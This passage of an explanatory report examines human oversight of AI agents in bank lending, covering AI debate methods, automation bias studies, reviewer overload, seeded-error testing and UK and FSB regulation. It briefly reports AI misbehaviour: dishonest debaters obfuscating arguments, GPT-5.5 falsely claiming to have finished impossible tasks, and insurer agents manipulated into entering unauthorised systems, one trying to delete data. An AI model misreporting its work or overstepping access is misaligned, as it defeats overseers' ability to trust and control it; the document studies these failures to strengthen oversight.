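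The rules for combining the estimates are the weak point. Suppose each of the importer's three largest retailers has a 5% chance of failing within a year. The chance that all three fail is one in 8,000 (0.05³) if the failures are independent, but one in 20 if the retailers are so closely connected that they would fail together. All three 5% estimates could be correct in either case, so a manager who checked each of them would not find an error in how they were combined.

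Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in a different field in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They consider AI agents that research whether a new AI system is safe, and argue that correct findings can add up to a badly overconfident assessment if people misjudge how the uncertainties are related. The uncertainties may be related because the same agents produced many of the findings, using the same methods and assumptions. Such connections are harder to find in a larger body of evidence.

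Splitting the importer's request among three specialist agents was already a form of decomposition, and it left out the question of whether the debtors were independent. To find such a gap, the bank would have to ask the orchestrating agent for the assumptions that connect the reports and require evidence for each one.

### Debate before a judge who is not an expert

Debate adds an opponent who has a reason to look for what is missing. It works roughly as follows:

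1. One AI system proposes an answer and argues for it, and another argues against it.
2. They reply to each other, and each concentrates on the weakest part of the other's case.
3. The dispute narrows to a point small enough for the judge to check.
4. The judge picks a winner. A developer can also use the decision as a reward in training, so that both systems learn to argue in ways that win.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One system writes a large change to a program, and another claims the change contains a bug. The two systems argue about one function, then one step in it, and finally which version of a software library the company uses. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the program. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, which would make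 honesty the best way to win.

Early experiments showed that AI could help non-experts even without an opponent arguing against it. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) chose tasks on which a model did better than ordinary people but worse than experts, an approach they called "sandwiching". People chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering 100 specialised exam questions, or 100 questions about a long story they had five minutes to read. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Only five people worked on each task, and the results exclude one person from each group who had done far better than the rest without help.

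Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate with stronger models as debaters and weaker ones as judges. The debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate helped these judges, and helped more when the researchers had made the debaters more persuasive. Another study found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no private text. The manager at the bank lacks both the time to read the documents and the training to interpret them. A debater can save the manager time by quoting the right page, but the manager may still not understand it.

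Carro and colleagues studied judges who lacked the relevant knowledge. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their subject. In the main experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

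| What the judges read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate between two AI systems | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI system arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate produced a statistically significant improvement, but the resulting accuracy of 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Confidence helped to identify the better judgments. In a larger sample that included people from the group experiments, the 28% who were at least 85% sure after the debate were right 75% of the time. Combining several judges' answers in a vote weighted by confidence gave an accuracy of 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

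A bank might want to save more of the manager's time by having an AI system judge the debate too. Results with AI judges were mixed. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could have been due to chance. When three copies of the same model discussed a case, a judge that was alone in having the right answer gave it up more often than a judge that was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it. Panels of different models did better in this respect.

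In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges were right 70.1% of the time when assessing COVID-19 claims with debate, compared with 78.5% for AI judges instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. The choice of judge may therefore depend on the subject. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

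### Arguments that nobody can refute in time

A dishonest debater can sometimes win by splitting a false claim into so many parts that its opponent can't find the false ones. Suppose one system defends the claim that the importer's receivables are genuine by dividing it into 3,000 smaller claims, one for each invoice. Its opponent has found that the retailers' shops are too small to sell so many goods, so some of the invoices must be false, but it can't identify which ones. If the rules require the opponent to name a false claim, it loses, even though both systems may have detected that the argument is unsound.

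In the obfuscated-arguments problem, the dishonest side of a debate turns an easy question into many hard ones, and the honest side would need an impractical amount of work to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this happened without prompting in earlier experiments.

Prover-estimator debate changes the opponent's task. The prover breaks the main claim into smaller ones, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a person can judge.

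In the importer's case, the estimator could give every invoice a 95% chance of being genuine without knowing which ones were false. The burden would now be on the prover, which made the argument complicated, to show that some of these estimates were unreasonable. If the prover could not tell the genuine invoices from the false ones either, it would fail and the estimator would win.

Under assumptions about how the problem can be broken up, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can always win, and that an honest estimator with a comparable amount of computing can win on average against a dishonest prover.

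A suitable argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not greatly change the conclusion. An argument that needs all 100 of its independent claims to be true is unstable. If each claim's probability drops from 99.9% to 99%, the conclusion's probability drops from about 90% to 37%. The conclusion's probability would barely change if the argument needed only 80 of the 100 claims to be true. The method rejects a sound conclusion if it has no stable argument. A bank could tolerate a wrongful rejection more easily than a wrongful approval, but the same may not be true for the customer.

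The method is still a mathematical proposal. Three of the paper's authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version and corrected it by redefining stability. The method also has not solved the problem of combining related evidence. Bowkis and colleagues warn that existing methods such as debate may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. One of those colleagues is Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate and co-wrote the prover-estimator paper.

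### When the more persuasive side is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a non-expert may choose the more persuasive system rather than the correct one. There is now strong evidence that AI can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems persuaded people more reliably than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did. The AI systems kept this advantage even when the human experts chose their subjects, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses.

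The advantage seems to have come from producing more information, faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length. A long, fact-filled explanation may therefore persuade a manager partly because it contains too much to question. The bank could limit each system to a short statement of its main points and the documents that support them, similar to the 100-word turns in the debates.

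This study measured how far people changed their minds, not whether they ended up with false beliefs. Persuasion can also lead people to the truth, and defenders of debate rely on this because the honest side can be persuasive too and can point out what the other side left out. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people became more accurate after reading both sides but not after reading only one.

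The one-sided condition is a useful test of explanations because most agents explain a single recommendation to the manager. The AI system argued for the wrong answer half the time, so judges would have scored 50% by always believing it, but they actually scored 48.8%. A bank's agents are right much more often, so a manager who believes them will usually be right too. But the manager is there to catch their mistakes, and on this evidence a well-written case for the recommendation does not help with that.

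Training may also make the remaining errors persuasive. Developers train models partly on people's approval of their answers, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that this removes the mistakes people notice and leaves those they are least likely to catch. A bank could create the same pressure by rewriting an agent's instructions whenever managers reject its reports. Over time the reports might become easier to approve without becoming more accurate.

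The manager also cannot treat an agent's account of its work as a record of how it reached its answer, as Marchal and colleagues warned. Bowkis and colleagues cite 2026 figures from OpenAI's own test of GPT-5.5, which falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. The test was extreme, but it shows why a bank should have the software that runs the agent keep a separate log of every search the agent makes and every file it opens. The agent's stated reasoning may suggest where to look in that log.

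### What each method would have done with the importer's file

All these methods depend on what information the checking systems can access. The shared director's name was in the financial-crime agent's search log but not in any of the three reports. The table gives the likely result with and without the log. No experiment has tested this case.

| Method | With the three reports only | With the search log as well |
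|---|---|---|
| Several systems vote on whether each report is correct | They agree that all three are correct | They probably still agree, because all three are correct |
| A critic reviews the whole file | It may ask whether the retailers are connected, but cannot answer | It has a good chance of noticing that one name came up four times |
| The orchestrating agent breaks the conclusion into parts | It may list the debtors' independence as an unsupported assumption | It finds the director if it lists that assumption and checks it |
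| Two systems debate whether to raise the cap | The opponent can raise the possibility, but has no evidence | The opponent has a strong reason to look for the connection and can quote the log |

Voting would have been the least useful, however many independent models took part, because models given the same three reports would all have missed a fact that wasn't in them. Han's advice to reduce correlation extends to using a different source of evidence, which would have helped more here than using a different model. A checker that looked up the retailers in the company register would not have needed the log.

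Debate with access to the log would have been the most likely to expose the director, because one of the systems would have had to find a reason to refuse. A critic with the same access and clear instructions to look for connections between the reports might have done nearly as well for less money. Forced disclosure helped a lot in Li and colleagues' experiments, which supports giving the debaters or the critic the full record if the law allows it and the log is short enough to search.

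Either system could then have given the manager a short note saying that one person was a director of the importer and of three retailers that together owed 60% of the importer's receivables. The manager could have confirmed this in the company register within minutes and, as a lender, would have known what it meant for the concentration limit. The bank would still have depended on the manager reading the note before clicking "approve".

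## Whether a person's approval catches errors

The importer's manager might approve the £5m even with the note about the shared director on the screen. The agents recommend it, and the manager cannot remember the last time they were wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people with this bias also discount information that contradicts the machine.

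*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as the manager would by reading the note and approving anyway. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a lender who normally asks who a customer's largest debtors are might skip the question because the agents raised no concern.

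### Other reasons for approving a wrong conclusion

A manager who approves a wrong conclusion is not necessarily biased. The bank would need a different remedy for each of the causes below.

| Cause | What the bank would see |
|---|---|
| Justified reliance | The agent has a good record on such cases, and nothing the manager could understand pointed to the error |
| Automation bias | The file contained a warning that the manager could understand, and the manager gave it too little weight because the agent recommended approval |
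| Fatigue | The manager catches similar errors in the morning and misses them late in the day |
| Lack of time | The manager catches similar errors when there are fewer files to read |
| Lack of authority | The manager saw the error but could not refuse, like the drone overseers without a real choice in *Don't blame me* |

The *International AI Safety Report* cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it took extra effort. A bank would create the same condition if its reviewers could approve an AI recommendation with one click but had to write a page of reasons to refuse it. Evidence on whether time pressure also increases the tendency to accept wrong suggestions is inconsistent, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology.

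Researchers can separate the bias from ordinary mistakes by asking people for an answer before showing them the machine's. They then count the cases in which a person gave up a right answer for the machine's wrong one, which *Stuck on Suggestions* calls negative consultations. This measure works only for people who can produce an answer of their own.

### Reviewers with nothing to compare

An accountant who expected a different figure from the agent's would be surprised and look again. The importer's manager has no independent view on whether the accounts are sound and expects no particular figure, so a wrong one would not prompt a second look.

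A small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that people are more likely to adopt an AI's answer when they have less confidence in their own. In the 206 cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, participants switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. Only 27 people took part, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. But a lending manager should have very little confidence in their own opinion about accounting, and so would probably switch to the AI's answer.

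Medical research suggests the same. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and people defer more as checking becomes harder. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI's suggestion.

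| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

After a wrong suggestion, the most experienced mammogram readers gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more often than right. The researchers made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, a much higher error rate than a bank would accept from an agent. Even the least experienced readers could interpret a mammogram, whereas the importer's manager has no training in two of the three fields.

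There is less evidence from finance. Choi and Xie surveyed 277 accountants and also studied how accountants used AI software at work. According to a summary by Stanford's business school, senior accountants stepped in when the system's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when the system had marked it as uncertain. A warning is of limited use to someone who does not know what to check next. The trade news site CFO Dive adds that less experienced accountants also sometimes used too little of the AI's advice.

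Knowing the field may not help a reviewer catch errors that are invisible in a single file. A refusal that results from discrimination, for example, can look like any other until somebody compares many refusals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as one designed to be fair. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission unit that reported the results, the fair AI did reduce gender bias, so changing the system reduced a bias that the overseers had not corrected.

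### How well experts resist

The evidence against experts is weaker than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers, who did unfamiliar tasks in which they had no stake. All four that found no bias tested domain experts on tasks from their own work, and three others with similar participants found only weak bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from West Point, the US military academy, had about 60% lower odds of following wrong AI advice on an easy identification task than members of the public. The study adjusted for age, sex and attitudes to AI, but cannot show whether military training caused the difference.

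These results support having the bank's accountant review the accounting report. They are no reason to expect the same of a lender.

General training in AI is a poor substitute for knowing the field, and it may not fully protect even people who know the field. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's normal recommendations, and the other half could consult versions with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of the physicians used the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Average scores for diagnostic reasoning were 84.9% with normal recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14 points after adjustment.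 No group worked without AI, so the gap includes the harm from bad advice and the loss of good advice on the same three cases.

A later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, showed half of them how accurate ChatGPT generally was, along with a traffic-light warning for each case based on ratings from three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only ChatGPT's recommendations, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The lights would falsely reassure physicians if the three models shared ChatGPT's mistake.

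Experts can also be too suspicious. Moone (2026), in *Study*, describes two experiments with experienced auditors in the Netherlands. Auditors who had just written about their weakest professional skill discounted good AI-supported advice much more than those who had written about their strongest. The researchers suspect that many auditors feel threatened by the new emphasis on AI and react defensively. A bank's accountant might therefore reject sound reports, which delays customers and can keep them from getting a loan.

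### When a reviewer makes the result worse

Experiments with planted errors show how people respond to bad advice. Most of an agent's advice is good, so a bank also needs to know whether reviewers improve the results overall.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better.

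The effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that shows both patterns.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
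| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. If so, the importer's manager is like the bird classifiers when checking the concentration limit, and like the review readers when checking the accounts.

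Those systems mostly predate generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI and again found that people with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this comparison cannot show that dividing the work caused the difference.

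A reviewer can lower accuracy even while catching errors. Suppose agents recommend approving 1,000 requests, and 30 of those recommendations are wrong. The reviewer catches 40% of the errors and wrongly questions 5% of the 970 sound recommendations. That stops 12 errors, lets 18 through and raises about 49 false alarms. About one in five of the recommendations the reviewer questions is wrong.

The reviewer's effect on the number of mistakes depends on how the bank handles those 61 cases. If domain experts examine them and always reach the right answer, mistakes fall from 30 to 18. If the bank refuses every request that the reviewer questions, it makes 18 wrong approvals and about 49 wrong refusals. That is about 67 mistakes, more than twice as many as with no reviewer. The bank might still prefer this if one wrong approval cost more than about four wrong refusals.

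### More work for each reviewer

The 40% in this example also depends on the reviewer having time to read the files. Agents can produce conclusions much faster than a bank can hire people to check them. The best evidence on what happens when reviewers can't keep up comes from software, where companies adopted AI agents early and keep detailed review records.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the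 load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. He and colleagues could not tell how many of these approvals followed a careful reading. They found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed low, and AI-written changes did not lead to noticeably more bug fixes within two weeks. These rough measures would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

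Other studies found similar pressure on reviewers. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 code reviewers said they had more changes to review since AI-written changes became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

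In financial review, too, an agent prepares the work, a person approves it, and approvals are easier to count than to evaluate. Banks also have a financial reason to reduce human oversight. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter in The Business Times from an employee of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent.

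But code reviewers are usually programmers who know the field they are reviewing. They can run automatic tests, and a company can often reverse a bad change within hours. A bank cannot so easily recover £5m from an importer that has spent it. The bank's rules may also require a person to approve every case, and then the share of files with human approval would stay at 100% however little anyone read. The shift towards approval without comment is therefore the finding from He and colleagues most likely to apply to banks, and a count of approvals would not show it.

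### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and concluded that they assumed an ability most people do not have. The policies took three approaches, and Green objects to each:

- Some restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm. An agency can satisfy them by adding a person who approves everything.
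- Some require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm's advice. Green cites evidence that people usually do so in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and did so more harshly for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score.
- Some require "meaningful" oversight, in which the overseer understands the algorithm and does not depend on it. Green replies that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and that automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check.

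His second objection is that ineffective oversight itself causes harm, because it makes a faulty system seem safe to adopt and shifts blame from the leaders who chose the system to the front-line workers who operate it. He argues that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides. Under his proposal, agencies could still rely on human oversight, but before using an algorithm they would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval.

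Green complains that no policy defines meaningful oversight, but Sterz and colleagues later provided a definition with their four conditions. When oversight fails, their approach is to find out which condition is missing. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people can improve on an AI system when they are better than it at the task, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that oversight fails.

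A signature may also serve purposes other than catching errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) assumes that a responsible human must sign and treats the effect on accuracy as a separate research question. The MongoDB employee argues that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene, as long as the bank can explain which risk the checkpoint controls.

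These answers work best for a reviewer who knows the field. When the importer's manager reviews the accounting report, Green's objection still applies unless the bank can show that the manager catches errors. A private bank can adopt Green's demand for evidence, though public approval has no obvious equivalent there.

### Testing with known mistakes

The most direct way to get that evidence is to use seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in cases to measure whether review catches them. The bank puts an error into a correct file and sends the file to the reviewer among the ordinary work. The reviewer knows that the bank does this but not which files it has changed. The bank's software must stop the altered file from taking effect, whatever the reviewer decides.

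Good seeded errors take work to make. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested AI models on financial documents with planted mistakes. The researchers used a model to check that each mistake fitted its surroundings, then had five experts remove any that had accidentally introduced further errors. They also limited the number of mistakes in each document to keep it realistic. A bank could follow the same steps to test its human reviewers, starting with mistakes its own agents have made. It should also seed integration errors, for example by giving two debtors the same director while leaving every specialist report correct.

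Suppose the reviewer catches every seeded error. The bank still cannot conclude that the reviewer never misses one. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of catching all n errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bank can look for the miss rate at which a perfect score would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the manager misses none of the errors in n seeded cases, the bank can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3 ÷ n. It needs 60 cases without a miss to show a rate below about 5%, and 300 to show one below about 1%. The rule applies only to errors like those in the test, so a test with 60 wrong totals doesn't measure whether the manager would notice a shared director.

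The rule also doesn't apply once the reviewer misses something. A reviewer who catches 24 of 60 seeded errors has a measured catch rate of 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 28% and 52%.

These numbers are hard to reach with one reviewer. If a reviewer reads 20 files a day and one in 100 contains a seeded error, 60 cases take 300 working days and 300 cases take more than six years. A bank will therefore struggle to prove that a reviewer is very good, though it will find out fairly quickly if one is bad. The bank could seed more errors, but a reviewer who meets them often may become more alert than usual. It could also combine the results of a whole team, but this could hide the weakest member's performance.

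### Second reviews and later outcomes

Seeded errors are artificial, so the bank should also look for real ones. In a blind second review, another person examines a sample of files without knowing what the first reviewer decided. The sample must include approved files, since these contain the missed errors. In the earlier example, the reviewer approved about 940 requests, of which 18 were wrong, so a sample of 100 approved requests would contain only about two errors. A second lender would probably miss the same accounting errors as the first, so the bank needs domain experts for this work.

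Two independent reviews of the same files can also be used to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose each reviewer finds 12 errors, five of which are the same. The second reviewer found five of the first reviewer's 12, or about 42%. If the second reviewer catches errors in general at that rate, their 12 are about 42% of the total, so the total is about 29. But if both reviewers tend to notice the same errors and share ten of them, the same calculation gives only about 14, which would be an underestimate.

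The override rate, the share of conclusions that the reviewer rejects or changes, is the easiest figure to collect. Some of the guidance Green examined warns that if people agree with an algorithm too often, regulators should treat its decisions as fully automated. But the override rate alone is weak evidence of whether reviewers catch errors, as a comparison of four reviewers of the same 1,000 conclusions shows.

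| Reviewer | Conclusions questioned | Errors stopped, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions every wrong case and no others | 30 | 30 |
| Questions 30 cases at random | 30 | About 1 |
| The reviewer in the earlier example | About 61 | 12 |
| Questions 61 cases at random | 61 | About 2 |

A perfect reviewer and a useless one can both have an override rate of 3%. A low rate may mean that the agents are good, that the reviewer is not reading their conclusions, or that overriding them is too much trouble. Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse, because a manager could meet it by questioning cases at random.

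Later outcomes can settle some of these questions. If a retailer does not pay an invoice, the bank can check whether the reviewer should have doubted it. But an honest customer may default through bad luck, and a refused customer cannot show that the refusal was wrong.

In financial crime, the bank seldom learns the outcome. It may never discover a launderer it missed, and when it reports a suspicion, the authorities decide whether to investigate. If no prosecution follows, the suspicion may have been mistaken, or the authorities may have lacked the time or evidence to pursue it. To measure how well people review the financial-crime agent's work, the bank therefore has to rely mainly on seeded errors and blind second reviews, and it needs experienced investigators for both.

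## What regulators require of the accountable person

Suppose the bank lends the importer the full £5m, and the three connected retailers then fail together. A regulator investigating the loss would ask who was responsible, what that person should have understood, and whether they could reasonably rely on the agents or on colleagues. The answers vary by country, partly because some rules apply to named people and others only to firms.

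### The Senior Managers Regime

In Britain, a bank's most senior people need approval from the regulators before they take up their posts, and each has a written statement of the parts of the business they are responsible for. This is the core of the Senior Managers Regime. Section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows the FCA to take action against a senior manager when three conditions are met:

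- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible for the activity in which this happened;
- the manager did not take the steps that someone in their position "could reasonably be expected to take" to prevent it.

The FCA has to prove all three. A loan that goes bad is not itself a breach, so the FCA would have to show, for example, that the bank had inadequate controls on its lending. Under its enforcement policy, the FCA compares the manager with a competent person in the same role at the time, without hindsight.

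The lending manager who approved the importer's request is probably not a senior manager in this legal sense. The FCA's basic conduct rules, which cover most bank staff, still require that person to act with "due skill, care and diligence". The accountable manager is more likely to be an executive who runs business lending and never saw the file. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to delegate only to "an appropriate person" and to oversee the delegated work effectively. The executive might therefore have to explain why someone who knew only lending was an appropriate person to approve findings about accounting and financial crime.

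The regime allows managers to rely on experts rather than know every field themselves, and sometimes requires them to seek expert advice. In guidance on its conduct rules, the FCA accepts that a manager is unlikely to be an expert in every part of a complex financial business, but expects them to know enough to understand the risks. Its examples of poor conduct include accepting implausible explanations from subordinates without testing them, and failing to get an independent expert opinion where one is appropriate.

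However, the accountable person cannot rely on an assurance without asking what supports it. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them then had trouble using their accounts. A sister company, Sabis, had built the system with many subcontractors. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed this outsourcing properly, including by getting enough assurance that Sabis was ready to run the system.

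Abarca's case involved a supplier's readiness, not AI, and he worked in the field he was responsible for. But a bank that buys an accounting agent is in a similar position if the supplier says the agent is accurate and nobody at the bank asks how the supplier tested it, which a manager can do without being an accountant.

### What British regulators have added for AI

Mills concluded in July 2026 that the Senior Managers Regime still applies to AI, but that firms and regulators will have to work out how it operates as systems become more autonomous. No firm that responded to the review wanted to change the accountability model, though many were considering how to keep complying with it. Mills expects accountability to become harder to trace, especially when models change over time and firms depend more on outside providers.

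Earlier in 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the financial regulators, called on the FCA to publish more detailed, practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers should have about the AI they are responsible for. The FCA committed in March to sharing examples of good and poor practice, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). It published them on 19 October, with 20 short case studies. They cover AI that a firm builds, buys or finds embedded in another product, and AI that staff use to support their decisions. The importer's agents would be covered even though a person makes the final decision.

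The guidance appeared on time but leaves much to judgement. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* lists the good practice the FCA identified: senior managers take reasonable steps to understand and reduce the AI risks in their areas, "seeking appropriate information and expertise where needed", and firms train the people responsible for oversight and do not treat it as a box-ticking exercise. The FCA also found firms that had introduced AI tools before deciding how to govern them. When risks emerged, staff at these firms had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions.

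These examples do not set a fixed standard for senior managers, such as a minimum number of test cases or a required qualification for reviewers. The FCA calls them "illustrative" and "non-exhaustive", and Mondaq reports that they create no new regulatory expectations. The FCA also does not want new powers over AI for now. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Treasury Committee on 13 October that the priority was to use its existing powers fully, according to Legal 500.

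Mondaq also suggests that a firm may be able to treat its AI use as relatively low risk if the AI has limited autonomy and humans are more involved, which would make parts of the guidance less relevant. The importer's bank could argue this because a manager decides, but it would be relaxing its other controls because of the manager's check without ever having shown that the check works.

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law firm Travers Smith considers existing governance rules broadly adequate while a person remains an operator, collaborator or decision-maker, but thinks governance becomes harder when people only approve. In these terms, the importer's manager is a decision-maker for the product report but closer to an approver for the other two reports.

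Buying the agents from a supplier would not transfer the responsibility. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) summarises the FCA's position as being that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms, technology vendors or language models. The FCA took the same view in separate guidance on agentic products. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the regulator expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates, and which controls would manage those risks in normal operation and under stress.

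The FCA's rules on reporting major incidents will also extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500. If an accountant noticed the shared director after the manager's approval but before the bank paid out any money, the bank would have to consider whether to report it as a near-miss.

### The Financial Stability Board's approval triggers

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published its final *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* on 15 October 2026. The 12 practices are voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks (DIGIT, *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services*, 2026). However, in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a guide to the June draft, the law firm Skadden expected the practices to influence national supervisors.

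The Financial Stability Board's (FSB) practices make boards and senior management responsible for the overall approach to AI. The amount of human oversight should depend on how important and risky a use is, and on the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). The FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents after the consultation. CNA reports that the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical for higher-risk uses, and recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

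An approval trigger is one kind of escalation trigger, which is a condition set in advance under which a case must go to a person. The June draft gave the example of financial transactions above a certain threshold, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). Suppose the importer's bank required human approval for any facility above £1m. The £5m request would have met this condition and gone to the same lending manager, who would have seen the same three reports. A trigger based on amount ensures that a person looks at the case, but not that the person knows the relevant field.

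The June draft also suggested that firms could adapt their human resources controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". The FSB removed this from the final version and instead advises firms to recognise that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The new wording suggests that the FSB dropped the comparison because it could mislead firms about how agents behave.

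An agent's abilities are less stable than an employee's. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that an agent's abilities can change over time, especially if it gets new tools or prompts. Employers also expect staff to understand the purpose of an instruction. A human investigator asked to report sanctions matches might still have mentioned the shared director, which the bank's agent recorded only in its log.

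In an FSB case study, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. A bank that relied on an induction course and an annual appraisal for its agents would probably miss such a weakness.

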